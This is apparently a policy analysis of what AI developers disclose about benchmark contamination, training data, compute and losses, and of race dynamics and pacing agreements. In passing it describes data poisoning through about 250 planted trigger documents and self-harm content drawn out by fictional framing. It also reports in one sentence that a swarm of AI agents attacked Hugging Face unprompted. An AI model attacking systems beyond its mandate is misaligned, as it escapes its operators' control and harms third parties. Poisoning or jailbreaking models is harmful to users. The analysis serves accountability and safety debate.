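A high benchmark score means less if the model was trained on the questions. Microsoft AI compared its science, mathematics and programming tasks for RL with the benchmarks it reports, and removed tasks that were exact copies, near-copies or very similar in meaning. It admits that its pretraining filters are imperfect. Leaked test questions sometimes produced odd results, such as programming data that improved scores on obscure general knowledge.

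Safety tests have the same problem, and removing duplicate questions doesn't fully solve it. The company's testers found that requests framed as fiction could draw out content about self-harm. The company used these examples both to extend its safety test and as a starting point for collecting more adversarial prompts. If it trained on those prompts, a better score on the test would come partly from the model having learned to recognise this type of question. An evaluator who knew that could write a different test.

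A developer can disclose this kind of overlap without publishing any training tasks. Learning that a model had practised on a benchmark, or that a grader had read 8% of its reasoning, would not help a rival build the model. The rival might learn which types of task were involved. A reader's comment under Redwood Research's article quotes a statement that Anthropic's error was confined to computer use, office work and a few science and mathematics environments. But every leading developer already trains models for such work.

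Developers are more likely to stay silent out of embarrassment than because of competition. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's processes because Anthropic had reported its errors, while a company that never looked for such errors would have had nothing to report. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts careful developers at a disadvantage, which a regulator could reduce by asking every developer the same questions.

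## Training data composition

Outsiders want to know more about a model's training data than whether it included test questions. Authors ask whether the developer copied their books, privacy regulators ask whether it used people's messages, and safety evaluators ask how much virology it kept in the data. Rivals are interested in the data too, because better data is one of the main ways to get a better model from the same chips. Publishing the data's composition can therefore be both hazardous and useful for accountability, depending on how much detail the developer gives.

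### Five levels of detail

Suppose a developer has trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. It could disclose any of these:

1. Types of source, such as web pages, books, code and synthetic text.
2. Named sources, such as a particular newspaper's archive, the websites its crawler visited, or the May 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl (a free public copy of much of the web).
3. Shares, such as 55% web pages, 22% code and 8% books.
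4. Filtering rules, including the program that scores each page for quality, the cut-off score, and the topics it removes.
5. The data itself.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms of access to training data. Membership access lets someone ask whether a particular document is in the data. Subset access covers part of the data, such as a random sample, and full access covers all of it.

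Publishing a random sample of training documents reveals the approximate mixture, whereas a single membership search reveals only whether one document is in the training data. If code makes up 22% of the documents, it will almost always make up 21% to 23% of a random sample of 10,000.

A rival could also combine the results of many searches to learn how the developer filtered its data. If it looked up 1,000 pages from one website and found 300 of them, it would know that the developer had kept about 30% of that site. With enough examples of kept and rejected pages, it could train a program to imitate the filter. A developer that offered searches would have to limit their number and check that people were asking about their own material.

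### Why the mixture and the filters are valuable

In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, better data improved compute efficiency much more than better model design did. Part of the gain comes from filtering, because most raw web text is repetitive or badly written. The rest comes from choosing sources and deciding how much of each to use.

Developers can choose the shares with proxy models, which are small, cheap models that stand in for the large one. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *RegMix*:

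1. They generated 512 random mixtures of text from a public collection.
2. They trained a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each mixture and measured its loss.
3. They fitted a regression that predicts the loss from the shares.
4. They used the regression to predict the loss for many mixtures they had not tried, and picked the best.
5. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of the chosen mixture.

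The large model did better than 64 others of the same size trained on other mixtures. The 512 small runs together took about 3 × 10^18 FLOP (estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens), or 2% of the large model's training compute. The results were also hard to guess in advance. Ordinary web text correlated more strongly with good performance than Wikipedia did, although most people would have considered Wikipedia the better source.

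Another method is to fit an equation called a data-mixing law. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, used the form

L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 × r_1 + t_i2 × r_2 + ...)

where L_i is the loss on text of type i, r_1 and r_2 are the shares of the first two sources, and the other symbols are fitted constants. If t_i1 is negative, adding more of source 1 helps the model predict text of type i. For example, suppose the loss on code is 0.6 + 0.9 × exp(−3r), where r is the share of code. (The numbers are invented.) The loss is 1.27 with 10% code, 1.09 with 20% and 0.87 with 40%, so each extra percentage point helps less than the one before. The developer has to weigh this gain against worse predictions of everything else.

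Ye and colleagues used their law to choose a data mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model. The model performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture, a saving of about a third of the compute.

A saving of a third is a weak reason to keep the shares secret, because a rival can run its own inexpensive search. It would probably have to do so even if the shares were published, since the best shares depend on the collection. A company with worse code or more books needs a different mixture. A very large run may also use up a small source and have to repeat it, which would change the best shares again.

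A filter is easier to reuse than a list of each source's share of the training data. Anyone can run a published filter over the same public crawl and get nearly the same text. OpenAI's one-sentence description of how it chose web pages for GPT-2 was enough for two students to build a substitute dataset. Naming an unusual source can also help other developers if none of them has thought of using it.

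### What copyright holders and privacy regulators need

Copyright holders need to know whether their work was used in training. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice several questions, including two about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised in November that the training questions were hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The Court of Justice doesn't have to follow this advice, but the case shows how hard it is for a publisher to prove that its articles were used in training when only the developer knows.

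EU law lets developers copy text they can lawfully access for data mining unless the owner has opted out. Learning that a developer used "news articles" would not help a publisher that opted out. A list of websites would help if it included the publisher's site, but the publisher may also need the date of collection and the name of the crawler to establish whether its opt-out applied. The list would not help a novelist whose book was in a pirated collection compiled by someone else. The novelist needs the name of that collection or, better, a way to search for the book.

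A privacy regulator can decide whether to investigate knowing only the types of personal data used, the sites they came from and which of the company's own products supplied them. During an investigation, the regulator can inspect the data in confidence. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used their own posts needs a membership search of the training data, which, according to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires. Questioning the model is a poor substitute because a model can memorise text without ever repeating it. The developer would have to check the identity of anyone using the search, or strangers could use it to find out whether a person had posted on a medical forum.

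### What bias researchers and safety evaluators need

Researchers who study bias want to know which people and languages are poorly represented. A breakdown of the data by language and region would partly answer this, but researchers need a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge how the data portray a group. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give rare viewpoints more weight during training. For many purposes, testing the finished model is more useful than examining its training data.

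Safety evaluators need to know how much text on each dangerous topic got past the filters, as in the disclosure levels Charnock and colleagues propose. The exact filtering rules are more sensitive, because a list of filtered terms is partly an index of dangerous subjects and shows how to word a document to get through. Developers should therefore share these rules with evaluators in confidence.

Evaluators also need to know whether the training data included their test questions. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. A developer can describe how it removed such overlap, but an evaluator needs to search the data for the questions to check. Giving the developer a secret test would spoil it, so the evaluator should run the search itself on the developer's premises.

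| User | Question | Least revealing detail that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright holder | Did the developer train on my work? | A yes-or-no search for that work |
| Member of the public | Did it use my personal data? | The same, after an identity check |
| Privacy regulator | Is there reason to investigate? | Types of personal data and the named sites and products they came from |
| Bias researcher | Whom do the data leave out or misrepresent? | Shares by language and region, and a random sample in confidence |
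| Safety evaluator | Could the model have learned this dangerous subject? | Amount of text on the subject that survived filtering |
| Safety evaluator | Did the model see the test? | A search for the test questions |

No one listed in the table needs the exact shares of web pages, code and books, or the rules for scoring quality. The common view of recipes is right about those details but wrong about named sources, dangerous-topic filters and searches, which some outsiders need.

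### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what providers must publish to meet the AI Act's requirement for a training summary. How much detail they must give depends on the kind of source.

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Names and links |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
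| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Its users | Which of its products supplied data |
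| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images, that the provider used. Small companies can list 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer. Providers report the total amount of text as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

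The Commission doesn't require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources or describe filtering meant to make a model more capable, but it does ask for a general account of how they remove illegal content. It therefore asks for named sources but not their shares, which is close to what the table of needs would suggest. The main gap is that it doesn't require searches, and only recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that isn't on the list.

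The campaign group Open Future had proposed precise figures for size and composition. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the Commission settled for broad ranges. These seem reasonable for size, since a rights holder can do little with a token count, but they make models hard to compare. Maynard, a blogger who collects training data summaries, notes that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with 3 billion parameters all fall in the top range.

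The rule about domains is also unclear. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports uncertainty over whether to rank websites separately for each type of content and how to measure size. If a provider ranked all its sites together by file size, video sites could push many newspapers off the list.

The AI Office checks whether a provider has completed the form properly, but not whether it used a particular work. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that rights holders still have to prove such use in national courts. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a formal request for information from the Office receives a second and can then be fined. Mätzler reports that the Office has also launched tools for complaints and for whistleblowers. Models on sale before August 2025 have until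 August 2027 to comply.

### What companies have published in Europe

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for such summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents they found against 242 checks. Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, though Microsoft had not labelled its document as an EU summary. Under the template's question about crawled data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

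These grades partly measure how well a company filled in the form. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness, but its model was trained only on licensed data, and the template requires almost no detail about licensed data. A photographer reading Bria's summary would learn that the company has licences, but not whose pictures they cover.

Providers had published many more summaries by August. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up the pages. None named the websites they had crawled. Google covered whole families of models in a single document, and xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. The Lab found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax.

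OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in September after enforcement had begun, names GPTBot as the company's crawler and GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 as sources of synthetic data. OpenAI says it may also have used conversations from ChatGPT and Codex. The Commission asks for a list of domains, but OpenAI gives only types of site, such as "legal and government resources". OpenAI also added a box marked "Other" to the yes-or-no question about whether it has licensing agreements with rights holders, and ticked that.

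The list of large public datasets also looks incomplete. OpenAI says it used public datasets of text, images, video and audio, but the only one it names is text from Common Crawl. If none of the image datasets was large, each made up 3% or less of the public image data, so there were at least 34 of them. The same applies to video and audio. This is possible, but OpenAI more likely left some names out. The AI Office could find out by asking OpenAI for the dataset sizes in confidence.

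### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have released since January 2022 (Goodwin, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). The summary must cover 12 subjects, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how it cleaned them.

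xAI sued three days before the law took effect. In its complaint it called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law takes its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First.

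Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to suspend the law while the case proceeds (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win but, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses, he did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI has asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Several groups filed briefs defending the law in July, including the Knight Institute, which argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. The appeal was still pending in late October.

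Companies have disclosed very little under the law so far. OpenAI's statement lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and paid workers, which is only the first of the five levels. The blogger modelrepublic, who generally sympathises with AI companies on copyright, thinks Anthropic's statement is no better and obviously fails to meet the spirit of the law (*Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*).

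Weak enforcement probably explains some of this. Shen and colleagues note that AB 2013 puts no agency in charge and sets no standard format. The attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private citizen could sue only after losing money because of the missing disclosure. By contrast, a company that admits to using copyrighted books may face lawsuits from their authors. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

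Even a detailed summary may be wrong if nobody checks it. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure to American food labels, which legislators often cite as a model. The Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products were mislabeled for vitamin A and C content.

### Does composition hide the important decisions?

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, agrees that the published summaries are vague, but argues that more detailed ones would not fix the problem. A description of what is in a dataset doesn't explain why the developer put it there. A crawler visits some pages before others, for instance, and studies suggest that the order can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Documentation written afterwards also tends to present improvised choices as a tidy plan, so readers can't see what the developer might have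 done differently.

Correcting bias in a dataset requires knowing why some material is scarce. If a dataset contains little Silesian, a reader can't tell from the share alone whether the crawler missed it, a filter mistook it for bad Polish, or the developer decided it wasn't worth including. Each cause has a different remedy. The reasons matter much less for copyright, since an author mainly needs to know that the copying happened.

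Developers often include a source because it raised test scores in small experiments, and the results of those experiments are among the most valuable things they have. A developer required to publish its reasons would therefore probably write something bland that outsiders could not check. The confidential documentation that the AI Office can request is a better place for this information. It already covers how the provider selected its data and the reasons for its main choices, and an official who doubts the explanation can ask for the records.

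### How good is the trade-secret argument?

A list of sources can be a trade secret even if each source is public, because finding the good ones takes work. xAI's trade-secret argument is strongest for unusual sources, small specialist suppliers and filtering details. It is weak for types of source, since every leading developer uses web pages, books and code. California's law requires only a high-level summary, and xAI's competitors have posted theirs without revealing much. xAI has also published an EU summary for Grok 4.5. The California law would threaten xAI's secrets only if a court read its 12 subjects much more strictly than companies have so far.

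The campaign group CAIDP objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from others. The complaint is fair but doesn't settle the legal question, because xAI could own its selection of data without owning any of the data itself. However, a writer who asks whether one book was used is not asking xAI to disclose the whole selection.

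Developers also have a practical objection to disclosure, because those who rely on datasets compiled by others may be unable to find out who owns the contents or whether they include personal information (Goodwin, *California's AB 2013*, 2025). A disclosure rule can address this by letting them write "not known", as the Commission does for some details. A regulator would still benefit from learning that a company doesn't know where a tenth of its data came from.

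Companies may withhold details about their training data more from fear of lawsuits than from fear of competitors. Orr thinks copyright litigation has encouraged this secrecy, and Shen and colleagues expect that some developers would rather be penalized for disclosing too little. Revealing that a developer copied a novel creates legal risk for the company, but it isn't an information hazard, because it doesn't help anyone build dangerous models.

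### Planting harmful data

Naming sources can also create a security risk. In data poisoning, someone plants text where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the finished model misbehaves in certain situations. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text. If this holds for frontier models, a developer can't rely on the size of its dataset for protection.

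Someone trying to plant text in a model's training data has fewer places to try if they know which sources the developer uses, and a better chance of getting past the filters if they know the filtering rules. A summary published after training can't affect that model, but it could help them target the next one, because developers usually reuse the same sources.

How much disclosure helps an attacker plant text in training data depends on what is disclosed. People already assume that developers collect text from large public websites, so confirming this gives an attacker almost no new information. Naming a small site that anyone can edit and that the developer trusts heavily is more dangerous, and publishing exact filter settings is worse still. Disclosure can also help defenders, because outside researchers can look for planted text only in datasets they know about. On balance, the risk justifies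 keeping filtering rules and a few vulnerable sources confidential, but not withholding the names of major datasets and websites.

### Would names without shares be enough?

The Commission's list of domains would satisfy most owners of large websites and reveal almost none of the developer's data recipe. If a developer had crawled 30 million domains, the top 10% would be 3 million names. An alphabetical list of them would not show which sites supplied the most text, how much of each site's text the filter kept, or how many times the model was trained on it. Most of the names would also appear on any other leading developer's list, since leading developers all crawl the same web.

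If a very large site was missing from the list, a rival could still infer that the developer had probably excluded it, and might test whether doing the same improved its own model. But the gain would be small, and some exclusions are predictable anyway because the sites block crawlers or have sued.

Names would not be enough for people with small websites, or for authors whose work appears on other people's sites. They need to be able to search the training data, and the Commission could make its voluntary recommendation on searches compulsory. Website owners could prove ownership by adding a code to their site, as they already do for search engines, and then learn whether and when the developer had used the site. The answer would cover a whole site rather than individual pages, so a rival could not use it to reconstruct the filter.

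Developers would have an incentive to answer "no". The AI Office could discourage this by searching the training data, on the developer's premises, for a random sample of the same sites and comparing the results with the answers the owners received.

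## How disclosed scale affects races between developers

A published figure can do harm even if rivals learn nothing from it about how to train a model. Suppose a company reveals that its latest run used three times as much compute as anyone had guessed. A competitor might order more chips, or cut its safety testing from two months to two weeks, only because it now thinks it is behind. This is Bostrom's signaling hazard, and it comes mostly from totals because they are easy to compare.

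If a developer reacts to a rival's disclosed scale by ordering more chips, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. If it reacts by cutting tests, an accident becomes more likely at any level of capability. Two formal models of technology races focus on this second reaction.

### A race in which information raises the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They assume that:

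- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

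When µ is high, skill matters much more than skipping precautions, since a team that drops all of them gains at most one point.

The researchers then work out the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety. With two teams, the winner's level of safety depends on what the teams know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, s = µ/2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, s = c/(1 + e).
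- If both teams know everything, s = (the winner's lead in capability)/e.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions. The third formula is easiest to understand when e is 1. A leader that gave up more than its lead for safety would lose to a rival that took no precautions.

Suppose µ = 2, e = 1, and the stronger team has a capability of 1.5. If it doesn't know its rival's capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. If it learns that its rival is at 1.4, it lowers its safety level to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. If it learns that its rival is at 0.5, it can take full precautions, and the risk falls to zero. Averaged over every possible weaker rival, the risk with publication is 33%, so in this example publication increases the risk overall.

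The next table gives the overall risk with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The paper's most surprising result is that ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A leading developer today can't choose to be ignorant of its own capability, because it tests its models constantly. For a company deciding whether to publish, the relevant comparison is therefore between the last two columns.

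Publication sometimes lowers the risk, as in the last row, where it falls from 56% to 42%. A leader that can't see how far ahead it is never chooses a safety level above two-thirds, while one that can see a lead of at least 0.5 takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, although they write in their conclusion, without qualification, that information increases the risk.

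### When information lowers the risk

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. The chance that a competitor wins is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores. The number m measures decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead wins the race. With a lead of 0.2, the stronger side wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

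They find that publication lowers the risk when decisiveness is low and raises it when decisiveness is high. In their main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the change comes at a decisiveness of m = 6. Two competitors that can see they are close will cut corners if a slightly higher score almost guarantees victory. If it only improves their chances a little, they have much less reason to take the risk, and a competitor that can see it is far behind has hardly any reason to.

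Publication may not add much risk even in a decisive race. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas describe the extreme case where the higher score always wins. With the same µ and enmity, they give a risk of about 49.5% whether or not the teams can see each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive, meaning that a small lead largely determines who wins, when the technology builds on an existing one and progress is predictable. Scaling laws make parts of AI development quite predictable, which suggests high decisiveness. But several companies are close together at the frontier and open developers keep catching up within months, so a small lead doesn't seem to matter much at present. This could change if AI systems began to do most of the work of building their successors, because a small lead might then grow quickly. The case for secrecy about scale is therefore probably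 stronger for the most advanced internal models than for ordinary products.

Hostility between competitors matters as well as the size of the lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that if competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In either case, news of a large lead would do little harm.

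Both of the main models leave out things that matter for AI:

- They treat capability as fixed, so they can't represent a company that reacts to a rival's figure by buying more chips.
- They assume that publication reveals a competitor's whole capability. A compute total reveals only part of it, and rivals can already test each other's released models, so real disclosures change less than the models suggest.
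- In their basic versions only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas every AI developer releases its models. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's precautions count too, and found that both sides become less careful because each bears only part of the effect of its own carelessness. If the loser's precautions count for half and enmity is 0.9, safety falls by as much as 45% in the case where neither side knows its capability.

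### What happened in earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union surprised American officials by launching Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had been in no hurry over satellites, but he then gave the delayed Vanguard project priority, and the United States launched its first satellite in January 1958. This public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead sped up the race.

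South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden, built its first bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. Its rivals didn't respond with programmes of their own, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this was because the rivals didn't know how far behind they were. This is plausible, but the rivals might have lacked the means or desire to build a bomb even if they had known.

Secrecy sped up the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and nobody outside could check. The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built quickly. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

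Uncertainty about a rival also drove the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

These cases are anecdotes. Each race had many causes, and nobody can rerun it with different information. Still, the cases show that both mechanisms are possible, and that an exaggerated claim nobody can check may be worse than silence or an accurate figure.

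The evidence for AI is also anecdotal. Ben Cottier estimated that news of GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months, but those companies both learned that scale worked and felt pressure to compete, and his estimate doesn't separate the two effects. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Much of the alarm concerned DeepSeek's statement that the final training run for V3 had cost less than $6 million. But Trump also welcomed the prospect of cheaper models, and the reaction doesn't show that any company cut its safety work.

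Companies recognise the general problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He was describing Anthropic's overall position rather than any published number.

Outside estimates of AI training compute could mislead rivals as the missile estimates did. A rival that believed the public estimates for Anthropic's models, which Anthropic says were typically too high, might have bought chips to match training runs larger than the real ones. Anthropic's December statement about compute reduced the pressure to buy chips, though it may have increased the pressure to find more efficient methods.

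### Why advertise the data centre and hide the run?

AI companies are open about their data centres and budgets, so fear of starting a race is presumably not why they withhold training compute figures. They announce gigawatt sites before building them and tell investors about enormous future markets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares based on a $30 trillion potential market when Amodei called for a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

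Announcements of planned data centers are probably more likely to provoke a rival than the compute total for a finished model, because a rival that hears about a new site two years before it opens has time to order one of its own.

Some of this disclosure has innocent explanations. A company can't hide the construction of a gigawatt data center, and it has to tell investors what it will do with their money. Some companies may also hope that a show of strength will persuade rivals to give up, much as states have tested weapons publicly to deter competitors. The missile race suggests that such displays can backfire.

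Companies that publicise their data centres but withhold the compute used to train a particular model probably do so for commercial reasons. A large data centre impresses customers and investors, while a model's training compute shows competitors how efficient the company's methods are. Fear of a race seems to play little part in the decision. Some safety arguments for secrecy may still be sincere, since a company can worry that a method will be misused without worrying that disclosing its compute will speed up a race.

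Karpf also questions calls for restraint. He accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would benefit the leader most.

### Agreed limits need some disclosure

The strongest argument for disclosure comes from the same concern about races. Developers can't agree to slow down if each suspects that the others are further ahead than they admit, and they can't sustain an agreement unless someone can check compliance.

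Each side's position also determines which agreements are possible. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because both sides gain from keeping it. But when the rewards for being first are high, whether rivals can avoid a race depends on the gap between them. If they don't know the gap, they can't tell whether the pact is worth making.

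Knowing the gap can also prevent an agreement. Suppose two companies have pretraining losses of 0.71 and 0.80 on the same test, and are considering a promise not to go below 0.70 for six months. The promise would stop the leader almost immediately, while the other company could use the six months to catch up. If the leader saw both figures, it might refuse to sign, or ask for a limit on the rate of improvement instead. But a deal made without knowing the gap would probably collapse when the companies discovered how unequal it was.

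Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a slowdown in September. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He did not want to halt training, but to give developers time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. The plan has three steps:

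1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
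3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank supervisor sees confidential accounts without passing them to other banks, and an evaluator could similarly confirm that a company had stayed under a limit without telling its rivals by how much. This would avoid most of the signaling hazard if the evaluators were independent and had enough access.

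Amodei also warns that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is presumably one obstacle, since regulators are wary of rivals that share confidential plans and agree to produce less. A neutral evaluator might reduce this problem too but would not remove it, because the companies would still be agreeing to slow down.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei had outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing the frontier.

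When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November, he linked to Amodei's September essay and said he hoped the figures would be a step towards "a shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said he hoped the field could agree to common limits.

Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosure and called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. He thought the trend within each company mattered most at first, even if nobody could yet compare figures between companies. He quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks loss is a natural basis for limits. Another METR employee was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute limit would not restrain those efficiency gains, but a loss limit would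 at least cover pretraining.

Anthropic published a loss curve 12 days after OpenAI did, an example of disclosure leading a rival to disclose rather than to race, at least in public. But one example may not predict what Google or xAI would do, especially since Anthropic had already endorsed pacing. The curves also give each company grounds for alarm. A competitor could see the recent acceleration that Cotra and colleagues found in OpenAI's curve as a reason either to negotiate or to hurry.

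### What the White House accord asks companies to share

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from breaking into systems.
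2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

As Mascellino describes them, none of these layers requires a company to disclose its compute use, cluster sizes or model losses to competitors or the public. Most of the information goes to the company's own board. The outside auditor checks whether controls work, which requires narrower access than Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators, although he later said the accord advocated similar steps.

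The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to Basu, Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

The accord's most useful provision for agreed limits may be a promise to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Altman argued in November that discussing the use of loss figures could further those goals. The meetings could therefore lead to a common way of measuring progress, but the accord doesn't set a limit or require anyone to bring figures.

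Prospects for an agreement between states look worse. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal on 2 October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei still praised White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline might help the two governments respond to an accident, but incident reports would not show either government how close the other was to a more powerful model. Each would still have to rely on espionage, satellite pictures and outside estimates, as the United States did when it overcounted Soviet missiles.
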